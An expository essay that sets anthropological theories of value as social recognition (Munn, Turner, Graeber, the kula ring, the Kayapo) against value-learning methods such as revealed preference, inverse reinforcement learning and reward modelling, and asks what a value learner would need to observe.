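# What a Value Learner Must Observe If Value Depends on Social Recognition

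## Two accounts of value: individual preference and social recognition

In the kula, a ceremonial exchange among 18 island communities of Milne Bay Province in Papua New Guinea, people give one another shell ornaments that have no practical use. White armshells travel one way round the ring of islands and red shell necklaces the other. Whoever receives an armshell must eventually give a necklace in return, and must pass the armshell on to somebody else before too long. A man who keeps his shells too long gets a bad reputation.

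Suppose a man on one of these islands has a famous armshell. Three partners from overseas want it, and each has brought him gifts to win him over. He gives it to the second. As custom requires, he says it is worth little as he hands it over.

A machine in the corner that recorded his actions and tried to infer what he values would learn that he preferred the second partner to the other two, and giving to keeping. After twenty such gifts, it might well predict the twenty-first. It would make mistakes if it took his modest words literally. It would also miss much that happens outside the room, including who held the shell before him (a kula shell has a history of its own), who on other islands will hear that he gave it away, and what those people will then think of him.

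A value learner is an AI system that infers what people value from data, usually individuals' choices or ratings, instead of being told. Some anthropologists, chiefly Nancy Munn, Terence Turner and David Graeber, hold that value becomes real only when an act or an object circulates and an audience recognises it. If they are right, an individual's choice is a small part of the evidence a value learner needs. The literatures on value learning and the anthropology of value rarely cite each other. The anthropologists wrote about islanders and villagers, so any claim about what a value learner would detect or miss in their material is an inference from it, not one of their findings.

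### What a machine can take from choices

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a way to study consumers without examining their mental states. The method, now called revealed preference, is to infer what a person wants from what the person chooses. If a shopper buys basket x when basket y would have cost no more, the shopper has revealed a preference for x over y. The economist then checks whether the same shopper ever reversed that preference by buying y when x was cheaper. If the record contains no reversals, either directly or through a chain of other baskets, then at least one utility function (a rule that assigns a number to every basket) fits the whole record, meaning that the shopper always bought the affordable basket with the highest number. Only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling them all would not change what the shopper buys.

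The data here are people's choices and the menus they chose from, and the utility function describes the person who chose. The man with the armshell can give it to one of the three partners or keep it, so his menu has four options.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) extends the idea to behaviour that unfolds over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning an engineer writes down a reward function, a number for each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. IRL runs backwards. It starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would make sense. The set-up has states s (how things stand), actions a (what the person can do), the probability that a given action in one state leads to another, and a reward R(s) for each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Write Q(s, a) for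 the total reward the person can expect after doing a in s, where s′ and s″ are the states that follow and E stands for an average over what might happen:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ·E[R(s′)] + γ²·E[R(s″)] + …

A candidate R explains the record if, in every recorded state, the action the person took has a Q at least as high as that of any other available action. People make mistakes, so many versions relax this test and assume that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a)), where a large β means the person seldom errs. The algorithm then looks for the R that makes the record most probable. There is always more than one candidate. Even R = 0 everywhere passes the strict test, because every action then has the same Q, so the designer needs further assumptions to choose among the candidates.

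IRL estimates what an actor values from a sequence of states and actions, but a designer has to decide what counts as a state. If the states list only who holds which shell, the fitted reward can depend only on that, and the learner will infer that the man likes necklaces, or likes his second partner to have armshells. The designer could add the man's reputation on each island to the states, but would first have to know that reputation mattered and then find a way to measure it.

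Reward modelling is the method most familiar from the training of chatbots. Raters see two outputs, A and B, and pick the better one. The engineers then train a reward model, which gives every output a score r, so that the scores fit the picks. The usual link between scores and picks is a formula that carries the names of two statisticians, Bradley and Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

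Equal scores give even odds. If A scores one point higher, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. Adding ten to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. The engineers then use the reward model to train another model, which learns to produce outputs with high scores. In some systems, an AI makes some or all of the comparisons.

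The score r usually describes a composite of the raters in the pool rather than any particular person. If seven raters in ten pick A, the best-fitting difference in scores is about 0.85. The difference would be the same if each of the ten raters picked A seven times out of ten.

These methods differ technically, but they all assume much the same thing, that a person's values exist before a choice and the choice partly reveals them. A strict follower of Samuelson would not assume even this and would describe only the choices. The anthropologists dispute this assumption more than they dispute the mathematics.

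### What anthropologists mean by value

Anthropology may not have a rival theory to offer. In *Prologue*, Otto and Willerslev recall that when they introduced a collection of papers on value, they took opposite sides on whether the discipline needs a theory of value or could even have one. Graeber (2005), in *Value*, writes that anthropologists talk as if such a theory exists, but that it is difficult to find one who will say clearly what it looks like.

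Graeber finds that the word "value" is used in several ways in practice. Politicians speak of "values" in the plural, as in family values. Economists use "value" to mean the market value of something, such as a house or a ton of pig-iron. In Ferdinand de Saussure's linguistics, a word gets its meaning by contrast with the other words in the language, so "red" means what it does because "yellow" and "blue" are there too. Anthropologists tend to suspect that these are all ultimately the same thing. Graeber thinks this could be true only if people shared some symbolic system that marks out what is important or worthwhile, from what to eat for breakfast to how they would like to be remembered after death.

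His history of economics explains why a learner built on choices leaves out such a system. Earlier economists distinguished value from price. In their view, people paid for a loaf because they already considered it valuable for some other reason. After the 1870s, value came to mean a subjective measure of desire and became harder to distinguish from price. By the 1930s, economists had found they could model consumers using only ranked preferences, and revealed preference dates from then. This gave economists a cleaner science, but they left the question of why people want what they want to other disciplines.

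A reward function puts everything on one scale. *It is value that brings universes into being* (Graeber, 2013) connects that kind of scale with money and the sale of labour. People speak of "value" when they sell their work, and money makes any amount of it comparable with any other. They speak of "values" in areas such as housework, art or religion, where work is not sold, and these values resist conversion. Graeber says nobody will produce a formula for how far one may neglect one's family in the pursuit of art. The designer of a value learner could easily reply that people do neglect their families for art, to some definite extent, and so reveal a rate of exchange. Graeber grants that people make such decisions all the time, but denies that they make them by formula. If he is right, a learner can still fit a rate to past decisions, but the rate only summarises them, and there is no particular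 reason to expect the next decision to follow it.

An earlier attempt at a science of values had the opposite problem. In the 1950s the American anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn defined values as "conceptions of the desirable", by which he meant people's ideas about what they ought to want. People use these ideas to judge which of their actual desires are legitimate. Kluckhohn sent students to Rimrock, New Mexico, to compare how five communities with different value systems (Navaho, Zuñi, Mormon, Texan and Mexican-American) dealt with the same environment.

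Kluckhohn's team had trouble getting from people's values to their conduct. Texans in Rimrock talked about "success" and Navaho about "harmony", terms that were difficult to compare systematically. So Kluckhohn added a more uniform layer of "value orientations", answers to questions that every culture supposedly has to face: are people good or evil, should they master nature or live in harmony with it, does the past matter most or the future? As Graeber tells it, the team could never get from answers like these to what crops people preferred to grow. The study came out without conclusions. A value learner has the opposite problem, because it starts with people's choices and, if the distinction between desired and desirable holds, has no sure way to infer their ideals.

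### Value as the importance of actions

Munn and Turner, working from the 1970s on, assumed instead that people ultimately evaluate actions, and things only as a result of actions. Graeber's *Value as the Importance of Actions* (2005) gives the fullest account of their work, with the caveat that it is his own idiosyncratic version of Turner.

The idea comes from Karl Marx. Graeber asks the reader to picture a pie chart of the American economy, with, for example, 19% for health care and 0.2% for the fine arts. The size of each slice is a crude measure of how important that category is to Americans as a society. Marx measures the slices in labour instead of dollars, so the value of a car is the share of everyone's total labour that went into it. This roughly works where there is a labour market, because clocks and wages let people convert different kinds of work into comparable hours. Most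 human societies have had no such market, but Graeber applies the principle to them too, defining value as the share of a society's "creative energies" that goes into something. He also says that nobody can quantify creative energies. This part of the theory therefore gives a value learner no target variable, but it implies that the learner should observe what people put into things as well as what they choose.

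On this view, people put most of their energy into other people. They feed and teach children, heal, befriend and compete with one another, and move one another through the stages of life, all of which Turner counts as production.

Producing something is only part of creating value. The anthropologist Jane Fajans studied the Baining, taro farmers in the mountains of East New Britain who have no chiefs, clans or initiation societies. The Baining believe that work, especially gardening, makes humans different from animals. But the most prestigious thing a Baining person can do is give food away, especially to children, who they believe are born rather wild and become human by being fed and raised. Garden work creates only potential value, which the giver makes actual, or "realises" in Turner's vocabulary, when the food goes to someone else.

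Baining neighbours also swap equal amounts of taro before cooking dinner, and when two Baining men meet on a road, each offers the other betel nut and takes some of the other's. A revealed-preference analyst would struggle to explain these swaps, since both parties end up with what they had before, and a learner that tracks only goods could not infer a reason for them. Graeber, following Fajans, thinks the swap itself is the point, because people without standing institutions have to remake their society every day, and swapping is one way they do it.

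Graeber's working definition of value in the shorter essay is "the way actors represent the importance of their own actions to themselves" within some larger whole. This definition is odd from a learner's point of view because the importance belongs to the actor, yet the actor cannot supply it alone.

### Why tokens seem to be the source of value

Other people can recognise the importance of an act only through a token they can perceive, such as a shell, a name, a diploma, a banknote, or a performance. In Turner's analysis, as Graeber sets it out, a token measures value, though not always with numbers. With a unique heirloom, all that counts is whether one has it. Other tokens can be ranked, and only money allows exact proportions. A token is also the material means by which value reaches an audience, and people eventually come to want it for its own sake.

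The wage is the model for this last step. Money represents the importance of work, and it is also the reason people go to work. The symbol therefore helps to bring about what it stands for, and to someone living inside the arrangement it looks like its source. Graeber sees the same loop in honours, which stand for honourable conduct and which people behave honourably to get, and in educational certificates and one-man shows at famous galleries. Marx called the resulting illusion fetishism. Graeber says it is not pure illusion, since in immediate practical terms the token does generate the conduct. But people lose sight of everybody else's activity, without which the token would mean nothing.

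Turner draws on the psychologist Jean Piaget to explain why people lose sight of this. While people are acting, they attend to their goal. To see how the action also reproduces a family, an office or a village, they would have to keep the viewpoints of everyone involved in mind at once, which people can't do for long. So they mistake their own view of the situation for the situation itself.

A learner trained on people's choices would see them work for diplomas and assign the reward to the diploma itself. It might predict their choices very well for years. The mistake would surface only if someone asked the learner to help people get more of what they value, because the easiest policy would then be to print diplomas, even though printing them would not supply the social recognition that gives them value.

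Tokens also differ in how much trace they leave. Money lasts, but a chief's chant exists only while he performs it for listeners, so anyone who wants data on it has to be present. Visible transfers can also mislead. Fajans distinguishes exchange, in which property changes hands, from circulation, in which valued qualities do. As Graeber reports her point, a person might realise the value of an heirloom shell in one place by giving it away, in another by displaying it in a ritual, and in a third by hiding it and making sure that others know. Video would record three different choices, even though each realises the shell's value, and it could miss the rumour that matters in the third case.

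### The audience, real and imagined

On this account, value is always a comparison that somebody has to make. Graeber writes that value "can only be realized in other people's eyes", but an actor takes only some people's assessments seriously and never thinks to consider the opinions of others. Graeber gives the example of a nineteenth-century German peasant and a Chinese merchant, neither of whom would have cared what the other thought of him. He also gives a less comfortable example, anthropologists and the janitors who clean their buildings.

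From this he derives an unusual definition of society as the actor's audience, meaning everyone whose opinion of the actor matters in some way. The actor's view is much simpler than that of analysts, who have never managed to say where one society stops and the next begins, because there are only overlapping processes. Since the audience almost never assembles, it exists mostly in the actor's imagination. It takes visible form briefly at funerals, graduations, weddings and games.

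In a large modern society, each person seeks recognition from several such audiences, in fields such as academia, sport, fashion or the art world. Each field has its own standard of worth, and people struggle politically over how the fields rank against one another.

More data would not obviously solve this problem for a learner. The learner could record everyone who was present when the armshell changed hands, but the people the giver had in mind may have been two islands away or dead, and some may never have existed quite as he pictured them.

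### Gawa: food, shells and fame

The theory rests mostly on two cases, the first of which is Munn's (1986) study of Gawa, a small island in the kula ring. *The Fame of Gawa* examines how the islanders create value. It mainly argues that the Gawan community establishes its own viability at home by achieving fame in the wider world of the islands. People elsewhere therefore largely determine whether things are going well on Gawa.

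The process begins with food. In Graeber's summary, Gawans reproduce their most basic ideas of value each time they feed a guest or a child. Garden produce is heavy and belongs to women, while shells are light and beautiful, travel, and spread the fame of men. Hospitality is the simplest way to convert produce into shells. When a host gives food away, he forms relationships through which shells eventually travel, spreading his name. Munn describes each step as opening a wider region of space and time in which people can act on one another. A meal reaches the people who eat it, while a canoe built for a kula voyage or a celebrated necklace reaches people much further away who have never met the cook.

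A learner therefore cannot observe the value of any single act in the chain when it happens. If it recorded the meal, it would see food given away and nothing received in return.

Gawans also see witchcraft as the opposite of value. In their account, witches eat without limit and secretly suck the life from the people around them, whereas a host becomes known by giving. At public events, senior men make speeches to persuade any would-be witches to give up their plans, and Gawans tie what they call the fame of Gawa directly to the success of those speeches. A learner that measured satisfaction by consumption would give the witch a high score.

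### The Kayapo: beautiful names

Turner worked for decades with the Kayapo of Brazil. The Kayapo describe a village as a large circle of houses around a central plaza with two men's houses, one for each half, or moiety, of the village. Most of the work of raising children takes place in the houses. People realise the value of that work in the plaza, largely through the public standing and performances of elders, who reach that position through other people's labour.

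The two chief Kayapo values are beauty and what Turner calls dominance, the ease of a man who need not defer to anyone. The Kayapo consider a thing or an action beautiful when it is complete and fully realises its nature, and the best example is a great ceremony that involves the whole community. At the height of such ceremonies, sponsors give certain children "beautiful names", usually with pieces of heirloom jewellery, which were the only physical tokens of wealth in traditional Kayapo society. According to Graeber, the sponsors come from one moiety and the children from the other.

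An anthropologist who went with Turner to the village of Mentuktire in 2014, on Turner's last visit, recalls in *The Fire of the Jaguar* (2017) that they arrived during a naming ceremony that lasted several days and involved the entire village.

Turner writes in *Beauty and the beast* that beautiful names divide the Kayapo into two status groups, those who have received one from certain kin and those who have not. "Beautiful people" tend to have wider networks of kin, with more access to resources and to leadership. The ceremonies also counteract the tendency of villages to split as households grow and divide. Turner (2003), in *The Beautiful and the Common*, writes of inequalities of value. The names themselves, however, are not ranked. Each is a value unto itself, and the only comparison is between having one and not having one.

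A Kayapo child who receives a new name has chosen nothing. The sponsor did choose, and a value learner could fit a preference to that choice, but the preference would not be what makes the name beautiful. The name becomes beautiful through a ceremony in which the village dances for days, and without it the same syllables would be only a word. Turner's admirers presumably like the case because it is so different from the shopper with two baskets. A sceptic might fairly answer that most of what people value is more like an ordinary choice of lunch than a Kayapo name.

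The village in the description is partly imaginary. Graeber notes that no real Kayapo village has contained two moieties since 1936, because quarrels between leading men split every one of them. Decades later, people still said that a community should have two halves, and for the ceremonies they improvise a substitute for the missing half. In Graeber's reading, they need the complete village because without it there would be no arena in which to realise beauty. This is his best evidence that an imagined audience can serve the purpose of a real one after the real one has broken up. But it is only one case, and a small community with a single paramount ceremony suits the theory unusually well.

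### Not a fight for prestige

Graeber writes that value's need for public recognition does not mean that people are "simply battling over prestige". The audience marks the extent of the society within which an act can count as important, but the act need not be done for the audience's approval. This matters for value learners because, if people were only after prestige, a designer could add a term for it to the reward function and leave the rest unchanged.

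Graeber presses the point against the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who describes art, scholarship and politics as fields in which people compete for various kinds of capital. Graeber finds Bourdieu useful for explaining how people get into such fields or get shut out of them, but much less useful for explaining why anyone would want to enter. He argues that some fields attract people because they are not competitive. As an example, he cites the anthropologist Catherine Lutz's study of overseas American military bases, where soldiers give free medical care to local people. Lutz reports that these projects do almost nothing to improve local opinion of the United States. But the soldiers always told her that this kind of service was what their job was really about, and Graeber suspects that many would not re-enlist without it. He concludes that people in such cases want to act selflessly for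 its own sake, not as a strategy for gaining something else.

The example is only an anecdote, and an economist could easily explain it by saying that the soldiers get satisfaction from helping and maximise that satisfaction. Graeber knows this reply but thinks it leaves out the only interesting question, which is why self-sacrifice should satisfy anybody. Both sides can predict that the soldiers will re-enlist, but they disagree about what would happen if the clinic closed and the army offered a medal instead.

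### Three readings of recognition

Graeber's texts support different views about how recognition bears on value, so this section draws a distinction that none of these writers makes. Its labels are new here.

In 2013 Graeber explained that he means "realised" literally, as "becomes real", and that this can happen only in the eyes of others. That sounds like a *constitutive* reading, on which recognition makes an act or object valuable and no finished value exists beforehand. Yet Graeber had earlier written that value "is not created in that public recognition", and that what people recognise was in a sense already there. He was arguing that women's daily labour, not the men's ceremonies, had produced the worth of ceremonial pigs in the New Guinea Highlands. This is closer to an *evidential* reading, on which recognition is a sign of value that exists without it. His distinction between production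 and realisation lets him keep both readings, more or less, because labour creates potential value and an audience makes it actual. But he never says how much value exists at the first stage, which matters a lot to anyone who has to decide what to record.

There is also a *motivational* reading, which requires less metaphysics. People want recognition as they want food or rest, some of them more than others, and will trade one for another. The theorists accept that people want recognition but deny that this account is complete. Still, a value learner can absorb this reading most easily, because it treats recognition as one more thing that people want.

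The readings differ on a gift that nobody ever hears about. Suppose the man with the armshell hands it over at night, and his partner drowns on the way home with the shell in the canoe. On the evidential reading, the generosity had its full value, and other people merely lack the evidence of it. On the constitutive reading, it never became fully valuable. The motivational reading doesn't address the worth of the gift. It implies only that if the man gave in order to be talked about, he did not get what he wanted.

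Each reading requires the learner to observe something different. On the motivational reading, the learner still needs to observe choices, but it must compare what the same man gives with and without witnesses, and know who he believed would find out. On the evidential reading, acknowledgements such as praise, titles and return gifts are measurements with error in them. To estimate that error, the learner needs independent evidence of the acts themselves, including the cooking and child-rearing done out of public view. If the constitutive reading is right, the giver's choice is nearly irrelevant, because the audience's responses constitute the value. No amount of data from the day of the gift would be enough, because the value was not yet complete.

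The constitutive reading also has a stricter form, in which the audience must be real, and a looser one, in which it can be imagined. Graeber asks only for an audience that is "at least imagined". On the strict form, a learner could in principle work from a very long record of who praised what and when. The looser form would require it to know whom the man was thinking of when he let go of the shell, which he may never have told anyone.

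## What individual choices can and cannot show

An economist can answer the anthropologists that people have preferences about anything, including what others think of them, so a man can want fame on distant islands just as he wants yams. If a value learner missed his reputation, its designer gave it too few features and should add more, such as who was watching, who heard about the gift later, and what they said. On this view, Munn and Turner identified excellent features to add, but were wrong to treat them as an objection to the method itself.

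### Recognition as something people buy

Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, worked out this answer in *A Theory of Social Interactions* (1974). The paper points out that earlier economists took such wants very seriously. Jeremy Bentham included the pleasures of a good name in his list of about fifteen basic pleasures, and Nassau Senior thought the desire for distinction might be the strongest human passion. These wants disappeared from economics as the theory of demand grew more rigorous, and Becker wanted to bring them back without giving up the rigour.

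In his model people want a few basic things, such as distinction in their occupation, and produce them from goods, time and the characteristics of other people. Those characteristics can include the opinions that colleagues hold of them. Call this respect R:

R = D + h

D is the respect a person would have without making any effort, which Becker calls the social environment. h is the respect the person adds by working hard, giving to charity or owning a beautiful house. All this costs money, so people spend on respect until the last dollar spent on it does them as much good as the last dollar spent on anything else.

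In an invented example, a man has an income of 100, and a unit of respect costs 1. He gets 20 units without effort, so his "social income" is 120. If he likes to hold 40% of that in respect, he wants 48 units and spends 28 to get the rest. His neighbour has the same income and tastes but comes from a famous family and starts with 40 units, so he wants 56 and spends only 16.

A learner that saw only the two men's gifts would infer that the neighbour cares less about respect, when he gives less only because he already has more of it. Becker admits that an outsider can't readily observe the social environment. He proposes to estimate it from how fast people's spending on respect grows with income, but to do that the analyst must already know how strongly the demand for respect responds to income.

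The economist is therefore right that the mathematics doesn't limit a utility function to baskets of goods, and that a value learner can in principle take recognition into account. But to do so, the learner must also observe the audience, which is roughly what the anthropologists wanted.

### Sending the witnesses away

Two rival accounts of the man with the armshell differ in what giving is worth to him. In the plain account, giving is worth 1, whoever is there. In the witness account, it is worth 0.1 for every person watching. Keeping is worth 0 in both. Both also assume that he sometimes errs, following the exponential rule from IRL with β = 1.

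With ten witnesses, giving is worth 1 under both accounts, so both predict that the man will give 73% of the time. A learner could watch ten thousand such choices and be no closer to knowing which account is right. Without witnesses, the plain account still predicts 73%, but the witness account predicts 50%, because under it the man no longer has a reason to prefer giving. Fewer than thirty choices without witnesses would, on average, put the odds at 20 to 1 in favour of the correct account.

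Choices can therefore show that an audience matters to somebody, and how much, as long as the audience varies. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved a much more general result. A learner can recover a reward function, apart from an added constant, if it sees how people with that reward behave in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors.

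It is hard to arrange a gift that nobody watches. The partner who receives the shell is there, and so is the machine, whose presence may change what the man does. The relevant audience also includes the people he expects to hear about the gift, and there could be many of them even if he gives it in private.

Even with a perfectly controlled audience, we cannot tell from the man's choices whether being watched makes giving better for him or keeping worse. Suppose he gives more readily in front of a crowd. He may enjoy the witnesses' admiration, so that the value of giving rises by 0.1 per witness, or dread their contempt, so that the value of keeping falls by 0.1 per witness. The gap between the two values is the same either way for every size of crowd, so the predicted choices are also the same. But a helpful assistant should presumably find him an audience in the first case and keep one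 away in the second.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves that when one variable, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does, observing people cannot determine the reward, however many people and environments are observed. A crowd that gathers regardless of what the man does is such a variable. The obvious solution is to let him choose his audience and see whether he arranges to give in public, since the crowd then depends on his actions.

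Rolland and colleagues also show that the reward is easier to identify when the designer restricts it to fewer features. The test with the two accounts was easy because it allowed only two candidates. This counts against the economist's advice to add more features, since each one gives the learner something else to get wrong and requires more variation in the data.

### A reward now or a reward later

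More than one reward function always fits a record of choices. Ng and Russell (2000) called this degeneracy in their paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Some of it is harmless, such as the rescaling of rewards that Amin and Singh (2016) mention in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. But reward functions that describe quite different wants can also fit the same record.

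One such case bears on the disagreement with the anthropologists. Suppose the man hands over the armshell this year, praise from his partner's island reaches him next year, and his discount factor is γ = 0.9 per year. Handing over the shell might be worth nothing in itself and the praise worth 1, or handing it over might be worth 0.9 and the praise nothing. Either way, giving is worth 0.9 in total when he makes his choice, so he behaves identically.

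The general recipe has the name reward shaping. Take any reward R and any function h that assigns a number to each state. The new reward is

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ·E[h(s′)] − h(s)

and it leads to exactly the same behaviour as R. In the example, h is 1 while the man waits for praise and 0 the rest of the time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this problem in both economics and machine learning. They explain why it arises: choices reveal only differences between options, never the total worth of any one of them. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), which restates a theorem from 2002, shaping is essentially the only ambiguity left for a single decision maker of this type, once the learner knows how the world works and how the person discounts.

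Rawat and Rust stress that rewards related in this way lead to different predictions when the world changes. If the boats stop and news no longer travels between the islands, the account that puts the worth in the praise predicts that the man will give 50% of the time, while the account that puts it in the handing over predicts 71%. Until such a change, a learner could predict gifts perfectly for decades without knowing whether the man valued the giving or the praise, which is the question that divides the economists from the anthropologists.

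A designer can check in advance whether the available data would be enough to determine the reward. Rolland and colleagues turned the condition in Cao and colleagues into a test on a single matrix, built from the discount factors and the probabilities of moving between states. For two environments with N states each, the learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2N − 1. The test assumes that the agents in both environments share one reward function, which is reasonable for two robots of the same model but debatable for the people of two islands.

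Ambiguity about the reward doesn't always matter. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that several rewards can remain consistent with unlimited data and still lead to the same outcome in a given application. This part of the argument matters for a machine that will run the boats, but not for one that only has to predict next month's gifts.

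Kula partners also respond to one another, which all these set-ups leave out. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a player who responds to another player's strategy. Watching one fixed pair of strategies may not be enough to recover the responding player's reward, or even to find a reward that would produce roughly the same responses.

### A giver who is wrong about his audience

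Suppose two men on the same island each give a fine armshell to a partner overseas. Each later hears from a traveller that his partner praised him in front of the whole village. One traveller is telling the truth, but the other made the story up to be polite. That partner had put the shell in a basket and told nobody.

Both men believe the same thing, so they act the same way. They are equally likely to give again, they ask for the same favours, and they boast as much. No record of their choices could distinguish them until the truth comes out, and it may never come out. Yet on the strict form of the constitutive reading, which requires a real audience, only one of the gifts became fully valuable. (If an imagined audience is good enough, perhaps both did.)

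People's choices depend on what they believe will happen as well as on what they value. Rawat and Rust describe the task as inferring a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor from behaviour, which has no unique answer without further assumptions. Economists commonly assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Occasionally they can fix the rewards instead and infer the beliefs. One study of professional tennis players took the server's reward as known, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and inferred what servers believed about where to aim. Nobody knows the rewards of the kula well enough to do the same there.

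Even rational expectations would not help here. Suppose nine in ten gifts win public praise, and every giver knows this. Their beliefs about the odds are accurate, but a giver whose gift goes unpraised still behaves like the others until he finds out.

A defender of preferences can reply that both men want real praise, not just a pleasant belief about it, so the deceived man hasn't got what he wanted. That seems right. But to find out whether he got it, a learner must observe what the partner said in his own village and to whom, whether anyone repeated it, and how people there treat the giver when he next arrives. The economist and the anthropologist would disagree about what the missing praise means, but both would want these same observations.

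A learner can also misjudge what people want if it overlooks their mistaken beliefs. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of Alice, who prefers coffee from a bakery to coffee from a fast-food chain. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she could reach through a building, but she doesn't know the building is unlocked. So she goes to the chain, and a learner that assumes she knows the route concludes that she prefers the chain's coffee.

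Rane and colleagues tested this with simulated walkers in three mazes. In the hardest condition, the walker didn't notice the shortcuts and reached its preferred goal in only one of the three mazes. A standard learner concluded, confidently and wrongly, that the walker preferred the other goal. A learner that inferred both what the walker wanted and how it pictured the maze got the right answer. When 100 people were given the same problem, their judgements were much closer to the second learner's than to the standard learner's.

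In the kula, the equivalent mistake would be a man giving modestly because he doesn't know that a famous trader is watching. The formula for the greatest possible loss from this sort of mistake contains the factor γ/(1 − γ)², which is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. The possible loss is therefore largest with people who look far ahead, and kula traders can wait years for a return. The successful learner had an easy task because its designers had told it that there were only two ways to see the maze, whereas nobody has a comparable list of the ways a man might picture his audience.

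### Telling a want from a mistake

So far the learner could assume that people competently pursue what they want, apart from some noise and false beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They model a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. The learner observes the behaviour and has to find a pair (p, R) that produces it.

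Such a pair exists for any reward, because we can define a planner that produces the observed behaviour no matter what reward it is given. At least three explanations therefore fit the behaviour of the man with the armshell. He may want recognition and be good at getting it. He may want nothing and give by fixed habit. Or he may hate recognition but plan so perversely that he always does whatever brings him the most of it.

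Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simple stories doesn't rule out the silly ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and reward together. Putting a minus sign in front of both adds almost nothing to that length, so the perverse story is about as simple as the sensible one. The story of fixed habit is among the simplest of all. Watching the man in other settings doesn't help either, which makes this ambiguity worse than the one from reward shaping. Whatever an assistant decides to do, its loss would be at least half the worst possible under some reward that fits the record.

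People routinely infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", not learned from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. A value learner would also need some assumptions of this kind.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes the assumption that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. This makes it very improbable that someone would work hard to defeat his own aims, so it probably rules out the man who hates recognition. It does much less to rule out the man of fixed habit, because following custom saves a lot of thought.

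### What alignment researchers take values to be

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want or value. Much of the field learns values from choices. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined what alignment researchers think values are. They started from four much-cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that were really about value alignment. Two annotators read each paper and answered questions about it. The review is also one of the few works to connect alignment research with anthropology, and it quotes Graeber's definition of value.

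The table gives the main results and how well the annotators agreed. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement two people would reach by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Finding | Share of papers | Annotators agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.541 |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.467 |
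| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% | 0.365 |
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.221 |
| Describes values "thickly" | 3% | 52.8% | 0.239 |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51.0% | 0.133 |
| Takes an individual approach, not a collective one | "most" | 60.8% | 0.028 |

A "thick" description of values includes the social setting where people live by them, while a "thin" one treats values as something to calculate with. The annotators classified 66% of the papers as thin.

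The finding about preferences is fairly solid, but it is partly a result of where the search began. Three of the four starting papers have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, and papers that cite them will tend to use preferences. The finding describes the line of work that produced today's chatbots and may not describe everyone who has thought about alignment.

The findings that would interest Graeber most are the least reliable. Annotators agreed only about half the time on whether a paper treated values as static. On whether values come from individuals or collectives, they agreed on 60.8% of papers, with a kappa of 0.028, which is barely better than chance. Smart and colleagues report an average agreement of about 85%, but the rows they publish average about 70%. They acknowledge that such questions are hard to reduce to two or three answers, and that they didn't resolve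 every disagreement. The review is therefore not reliable proof that the field ignores collective value. The papers may say too little about where values come from for two careful readers to tell.

### The case against preferences

Tan and colleagues argue against the whole practice of aligning AI with preferences, partly because a preference only ranks one option above another, without the reason for the ranking. People usually do have reasons, which involve ideas such as beauty, honesty or health, and they construct their preferences from these as they go. A learner that knows only the ranking will struggle to predict what people would endorse in a new situation.

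They propose to model a decision in three steps instead. The person evaluates the options separately by each value that applies, then weighs these verdicts against one another where possible, and then decides. Sometimes the weighing fails, and neither option is better, but they are not equal either. One example is choosing between staying in a democracy at risk of severe poverty and moving to a rich country without political freedom. An ordinary utility function cannot represent this, because it gives every option a number.

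Tan and colleagues come closest to the anthropologists when they discuss how other people influence preferences. They argue that most alignment methods treat preferences as static and "asocial", meaning independent of other people's preferences and of social norms. A designer could let one person's utility depend on the utilities of others, much as Becker did. Tan and colleagues consider this a partial solution because it can represent a parent's concern for a child but can't distinguish that concern from the influence of an oppressive norm, which also shapes what people prefer.

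They also reply to the advice to add more features that a machine can't tell whether a research paper is novel from its text alone, because novelty depends on everything else in the field. Recognition seems similar. To fill in a "recognised" column for the armshell, the designer would have to do most of an ethnography, learning whose opinion counts, what those people already think of the giver, and that a man who calls his own gift worthless is being polite. The economist is right that recognition can go into the utility function, but the advice doesn't include a way to compute it.

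There is still a reasonable case for learning from preferences. Tan and colleagues themselves accept that learning a single reward is fine in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are happy to trade one value against another. A defender could add that most of an AI assistant's tasks are like this. The three-step model also ends in an ordering of the options, though sometimes an incomplete one, so a defender might accept it as an account of where preferences come from and keep learning from them.

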